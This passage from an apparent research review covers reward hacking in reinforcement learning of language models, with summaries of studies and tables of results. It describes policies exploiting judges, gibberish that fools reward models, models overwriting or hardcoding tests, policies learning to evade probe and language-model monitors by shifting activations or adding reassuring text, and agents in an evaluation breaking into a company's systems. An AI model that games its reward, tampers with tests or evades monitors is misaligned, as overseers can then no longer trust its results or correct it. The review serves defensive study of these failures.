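Each of the 36 main runs lasted 300 GRPO steps. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four judges, two difficulty levels and three seeds. Nine more tested three other judges on hard problems, and three control runs started without planted answers. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 evaluation problems twice. For each family, the researchers measured the share of the 200 answers that belonged to it, were wrong and fooled the judge. They counted a family as exploited once this share was at least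 5 percentage points above its starting value in two evaluations in a row, and took the first of the two as the onset.

The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first family it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right family in six runs, and the policy's habits alone did so in two. The judge's overall accuracy was misleading. Of two closely related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in only one.

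All 12 runs used hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight tries. GRPO gives rare rewards more weight, so a rewarded answer has an advantage of about 1.9 if the judge accepts 20% of the answers and 0.7 if it accepts 64%. A false success therefore has a large effect on the training of an attacker that rarely succeeds.

Blocking a loophole may only redirect the policy to another one. In two repeated runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited another pattern instead, starting only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. Exposure predicts only the first loophole. Once one pattern fills most of the outputs, another that fools the judge more often can replace it.

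The 12 successful predictions are not fully independent, because the runs started from only three policies. In a more convincing test, Lyu and colleagues planted just two families, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose pairs for which exposure disagreed with one of the simpler measures. Their prediction, recorded before training, was right in all six runs. It is still uncertain how often policies find such loopholes without planted examples. Even with a judge that accepted every such answer, the original model's exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times lower than that of any family exploited first.

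The test is practical to run before an attack search because measuring the policy's tendencies took only 4,000 samples, about 5% of the responses in one training run. But the developer needs a list of suspected patterns, and a search can find patterns that nobody would think to list.

### Top marks for gibberish

Developers often train chat models with a reward model, which gives each answer a single score meant to reflect human preferences. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train attacker language models to earn high scores from two reward models. A fixed substitution replaced the attacker's tokens with others before scoring, so the reward model received text that people would recognize as gibberish. The attacker learned only from the scores.

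They tested each reward model on 100 prompts with eight outputs per prompt. The table shows the average score and how often an output scored higher than an answer by GPT-5 to the same prompt:

| Text | Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork reward model based on Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 (0% higher) | −7.94 (1% higher) |
| Trained gibberish, first substitution | 33.64 (97.6% higher) | 16.86 (97.9% higher) |
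| Trained gibberish, second substitution | 43.78 (100% higher) | 14.81 (92.9% higher) |

The Llama-based model had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. A high rank for judging ordinary answers therefore doesn't mean that a reward model can withstand a search for its errors.

Training found particular sequences that the reward models overrate. The models don't overrate nonsense in general, since random tokens scored low. Some of the sequences worked only at full length, so a test on short excerpts would have missed the problem. In the first attack on the Llama-based model, outputs of 2,048 tokens had an average score above 30, but the same outputs cut to 1,792 tokens averaged about 7.

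This was a deliberate attack, with scrambled output and no penalty for drifting from the original model. Ordinary training starts from readable text and usually includes such a penalty, so it is much less likely to produce gibberish. The result still shows that a high score can be almost unrelated to quality outside the range of normal answers.

### Success with less variety

An attacker can also be less useful than its developer hoped without fooling the judge. If one kind of attack works, the attacker can maximize its reward by repeating it. The tester also wanted to find different weaknesses, but the reward didn't measure that. Repeating the attack isn't reward hacking if the reward was meant to measure success on each attempt.

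*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured this loss of diversity while training an attacker based on Qwen2.5-14B against a defender based on Phi-4-mini. Each of the three runs had 12 rounds, and each round updated the attacker twice with GRPO and then the defender once. Before each of its updates, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. Each attack earned a reward of 1 if a classifier judged from the defender's reply that it had succeeded, and 0 otherwise.

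Tava measured variety on 26 other requests, with eight attacks per request:

diversity retention = average distance between attacks after training / average distance before training

The distance is between the embeddings of two attacks on the same request. A retention of 1 means the attacks are as varied as at the start. Retention was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 at the end of the three runs, while the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded had risen from at most 4% to 85%, 58% and 77%. Requests presented as fiction or as a thought experiment made up 14% of successful attacks early in training and 63% at the end.

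In two runs, variety rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level before it fell, so a short experiment could have led to the opposite conclusion. The attacks also became longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, retention was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, which suggests that length explains some of the loss but not most.

Updating the defender could plausibly increase or reduce variety. It might force the attacker to look for new methods, or leave fewer methods that still work. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compared three versions of the training, with one run each:

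| | Defender updated | Defender frozen | Defender updated, attacker's learning rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retention after 12 attacker updates | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Diversity retention after 24 attacker updates | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| First update with retention below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Successful attacks after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

Updating the defender delayed the loss of variety by about six attacker updates but didn't prevent it. Even the delay is uncertain, because the first two versions already differed in retention by 0.16 at the first defender update, though their settings had been identical until then. Halving the learning rate preserved more variety, partly because the attacker learned more slowly and succeeded less often.

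The reward is probably the main reason the attacks became less varied. New attacks that most resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than the others, even against the frozen defender. Successful attacks were also more alike than attacks in general at each of the 72 attacker updates in the first study. Each update made the successful attacks more likely, so the next batch was usually less varied. Near the end of the run with an updated defender, 83% to 88% of the attacks began with the same four words.

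Some of this narrowing could still be reward hacking. A single classifier judged the attacks, and nobody checked its verdicts by hand. If it wrongly counts more replies to the favoured opening as successes, the attacker is exploiting the classifier as well as repeating itself. Success rates wouldn't reveal either problem. After 24 updates, at least one of eight attacks succeeded on every test request in all three versions. A novelty reward is the obvious remedy for the loss of variety, but neither study tried one.

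### A second judge and a human reader

The simplest check for hacking is to evaluate the trained policy with a judge that didn't supply its reward. This helps less when the two judges make the same mistakes. In the example with 95 true and 198 false successes, a second judge with the same error rates but independent errors would accept about 90 of the true ones and 4 of the false ones, so 4% of the attempts that both judges accept would be false. If the second judge shared half of the first judge's false acceptances, 99 false successes would remain, and 52% of the jointly accepted attempts would be false.

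Language model judges seem to share weaknesses. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a model to write code while a judge checked for cheating. In three training runs, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. The estimates are rough because there were so few runs, and Wong and colleagues note that stronger judges or better prompts might do better. A program that runs the code against hidden tests is probably more independent than another language model reading the same text.

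People can check a random sample of rewarded attempts. If 68% of them are false successes, a sample of 100 will usually put the share between 59% and 77%, which is precise enough to justify stopping the run. Reading a few examples would expose crude cases, such as NVIDIA's attacker that earned its reward by asking for harmless scripts. Rare exploits are harder to find. If an exploit accounts for 1% of rewarded attempts, a sample of 100 misses it 37% of the time. Sampling throughout training helps because successful exploits become more common as training continues.

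Lyu and colleagues used small human audits to test their measuring tools. Their rule-based checker agreed with a blind human check on 195 of 200 responses, and the other five were correct answers in the wrong format. Two people also labelled 150 responses by family, and the program's labels were right on all of them. Audits of this size take little work, but they can't replace an automatic judge during training, since Tava's first study alone produced 110,592 attacks. Auditors also need enough expertise to tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds dangerous.

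### Staying close to ordinary language

The penalty for drifting from the original model is easiest to calculate for a policy that always writes the same text:

penalty = β × (−log p)

where β (beta) is the penalty weight and p is the original model's probability of writing that text. With β = 0.005, the weight in Tava's experiments, a short text that the original model would write once in 10,000 attempts costs only 0.046. That is small compared with a reward of 1. A 2,000-token string of gibberish in which each token has a probability of 1% costs 46. The penalty therefore works well against long gibberish but hardly discourages a short exploit in normal language.

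Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, measured what such a penalty gains and costs. They trained three language models in three settings: sycophancy, where the model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees, overlong summaries, and gaming of programming tests. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | PPO | PPO with drift penalty | PPO with retrained reward model | PPO with auditor |
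|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Summary length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 | 184 | 157 |
| Summary quality (ROUGE-L) | 22.8 | 24.1 | 23.5 | 23.8 | 25.0 |
| Gaming of programming tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Problems solved on the first try | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

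The drift penalty undid about 40% of the rise in sycophancy and length, but only 25% of the rise in test gaming. It also removed between a quarter and a half of the improvement on the three quality measures. The penalty applies to every departure from the original model, whether the change is an exploit or an improvement.

### Training an auditor against a hacker

Beigi and colleagues' method, adversarial reward auditing, tries to remove only the exploits. It first trains two opposing models, a hacker and an auditor, while keeping the reward model fixed. The hacker is a language model trained with PPO to score highly without being detected by the auditor. The auditor is a small classifier that uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability A that an answer is genuine. It is trained on answers that people preferred and on suspicious answers from the hacker. An answer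 is suspicious if it scores higher than the preferred answer but the activations it produces don't shift in the direction that usually separates preferred answers from rejected ones.

The second stage is ordinary training with a modified reward:

new reward = score × A^γ

The exponent γ, which is not a discount factor here, controls how much doubt reduces the reward. Beigi and colleagues tested 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits that the reward model scored nearly equally, at 0.91 and 0.89 on average. The auditor gave the genuine answers an average A of 0.89 and the exploits 0.21. With γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%.

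The auditor gave the best results in all three settings. The retrained reward model did worse despite learning from the same hacker's answers, so those answers alone don't explain the improvement. Even with the auditor, the policy gamed programming tests in 18.4% of cases, nearly five times as often as before reinforcement learning. The auditor also misclassified about 4% to 9% of answers, depending on the setting and the kind of error.

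The method needs access to the reward model's activations, which rules out most commercial judges. Auditors also work less well on unfamiliar exploits. Those trained on sycophancy recognized length exploits fairly well, and vice versa, but neither kind did much better than chance at recognizing test gaming. This is a serious limitation because hacking can spread between settings. Training a hacker only to game programming tests raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%.

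The policy could also learn to evade the auditor, which doesn't change during the second stage. Beigi and colleagues expect the earlier contest to have prepared the auditor for this, and their results support that for the training they ran. The formula also works as intended only when scores are positive. If a reward model gives an exploit −3, multiplying by 0.05 raises its reward to −0.15. Scores from models like Skywork's, which can be negative, would need rescaling first.

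### Does the policy stop hacking or satisfy the monitor?

Wong and colleagues added a monitor to training and penalized outputs that it flagged. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the tests, using ten seeds for each version. The model received a reward of 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. They counted a run as hacked if more responses used the loophole than solved the problem, or if the model's ability collapsed.

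The two monitors tested were a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the policy's own activations, and a large language model that reads the code. With simple penalties, most runs still ended in reward hacking.

For comparison, they simulated monitors that made random mistakes. With 90% accuracy and a penalty of 3, an overwritten test earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns more, at 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. Hacking earns more once accuracy drops below about 83%. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy worked at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. The policy can learn which hacks a real monitor tends to miss, whereas random mistakes have no pattern to learn. If a real monitor catches only half of the hacks, each one earns 2.0 on average.

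With the probe as the monitor, the policy first moved towards hacks the probe already tended to miss. Later its activations changed, so that the probe scored the same text as less suspicious than it would have in the original model. With the language model judge, hacks more often came with reassuring material. The share followed by an explanation rose from 5% without monitoring to 29% with it, and the share that printed labelled test results from 5% to 21%. Each feature was only weakly correlated with the judge's errors, so these additions probably explain only part of the evasion.

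Under simple penalties, the policy mostly learned to pass the monitor's checks. Stronger penalties reduced hacking but also encouraged the policy to evade the probe. In the most extreme version, 40% of runs collapsed into wrong answers. Wong and colleagues also tried dropping flagged outputs from training instead of penalizing them. This prevented the change in activations when the probe did the flagging, although some runs still hacked in ways the probe missed. Dropping outputs flagged by the judge made no difference.

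The hacking rate alone can't show whether a policy is learning to evade its monitor. Wong and colleagues trained another probe on examples of this particular hack from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe in place, hacking never became established and the activations didn't shift. With new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the activations shifted about as much as they had with the first probe. In those runs, the policy was learning to evade the monitor even while its behaviour looked better.

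Easier problems also reduced hacking. Without a monitor, all runs on the hardest problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easiest. Lyu and colleagues likewise found exploitation only on hard problems. When honest attempts often succeed, the policy gains less from exploiting a loophole.

Wong and colleagues then combined three changes. They lowered the alarm threshold, used easier problems, and either used a stronger judge or, if the monitor was a probe, dropped flagged outputs. In a medical chat task where the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, hacking fell by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography task where invented details raised the reward, the judge version reduced hacking by 86 points, but the probe version reduced it by only 9.

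The researchers could confirm that these reductions are real because they knew the loopholes and could label every hack without relying on the monitor. Developers who don't know the loophole lack those labels, and the monitor raises fewer alarms both when hacking stops and when the policy learns to hide it. These developers therefore need at least one check that never affects training.

### A way to report a broken test

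Some models cheat because an honest solution can't earn the reward. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's review of the incident listed difficult tasks without a safe exit as a contributing factor, as Gomez notes in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026). She tested whether giving models such an exit reduces reward hacking.

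Eight frontier models attempted nine programming problems whose tests were defective, for example because they rejected valid solutions. Gomez counted a run as hacked if the model wrote in expected answers instead of computing them, or changed the test files. Some models could use a tool to report a problem to an independent authority, some received a written policy against these hacks, and some had both. Each condition had 360 runs:

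| What the model had | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction in the prompt | 16.9% |
| Reporting channel | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting channel and written policy | 5.3% |

Both the channel and the policy reduced hacking, and the policy had the larger effect. Together they cut the odds of hacking by a factor of 9.2, close to the 8.8 expected from multiplying their separate effects, so each seems to add to the other. The share of problems solved hardly changed, rising from 50.6% to 52.5%. Runs that included a report almost never included a hack. The reports also revealed defects that monitoring the models' reasoning had missed, which raised the share of defects found by 10.1 percentage points.

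The effect varied by model. With both measures, six models stopped hacking, and two Gemini models accounted for all the remaining cases. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, hacked more often with only the channel or only the policy than with neither. Gomez included only models that hacked in at least 8% of baseline runs. Hacking rates varied widely among the nine problems, so the average could be quite different on another set of problems.

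None of the models trained with the channel, so the experiment doesn't show how a policy would use it if reports earned rewards. Suppose a correct solution earns 1, the policy solves 35% of problems, and every report earns 0.5. The policy would then earn more by reporting every problem as defective. Rewarding only confirmed defects removes that incentive, but someone has to check the reports.

### Checks for the three tasks

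Gaming looks different in each of the three tasks, and so do the checks that expose it:

| Task | What the search exploits | How it shows | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing hyperparameters | Noise in the validation score, or errors of the judge | The winning setting does worse on new data or with another judge | Retest the leading settings on held-out data with a separate judge |
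| Constructing triggers | Failed attacks that the judge accepts, or false triggers in trigger inversion | The reward rises, but the replies are harmless, or ordinary words look like planted triggers | Have people read a random sample of rewarded attempts, and compare suspected triggers on a clean model |
| Deciding in a monitor | Missed harm that nobody discovers | Recorded costs are low and the monitor rarely escalates | Audit a random sample of accepted outputs |
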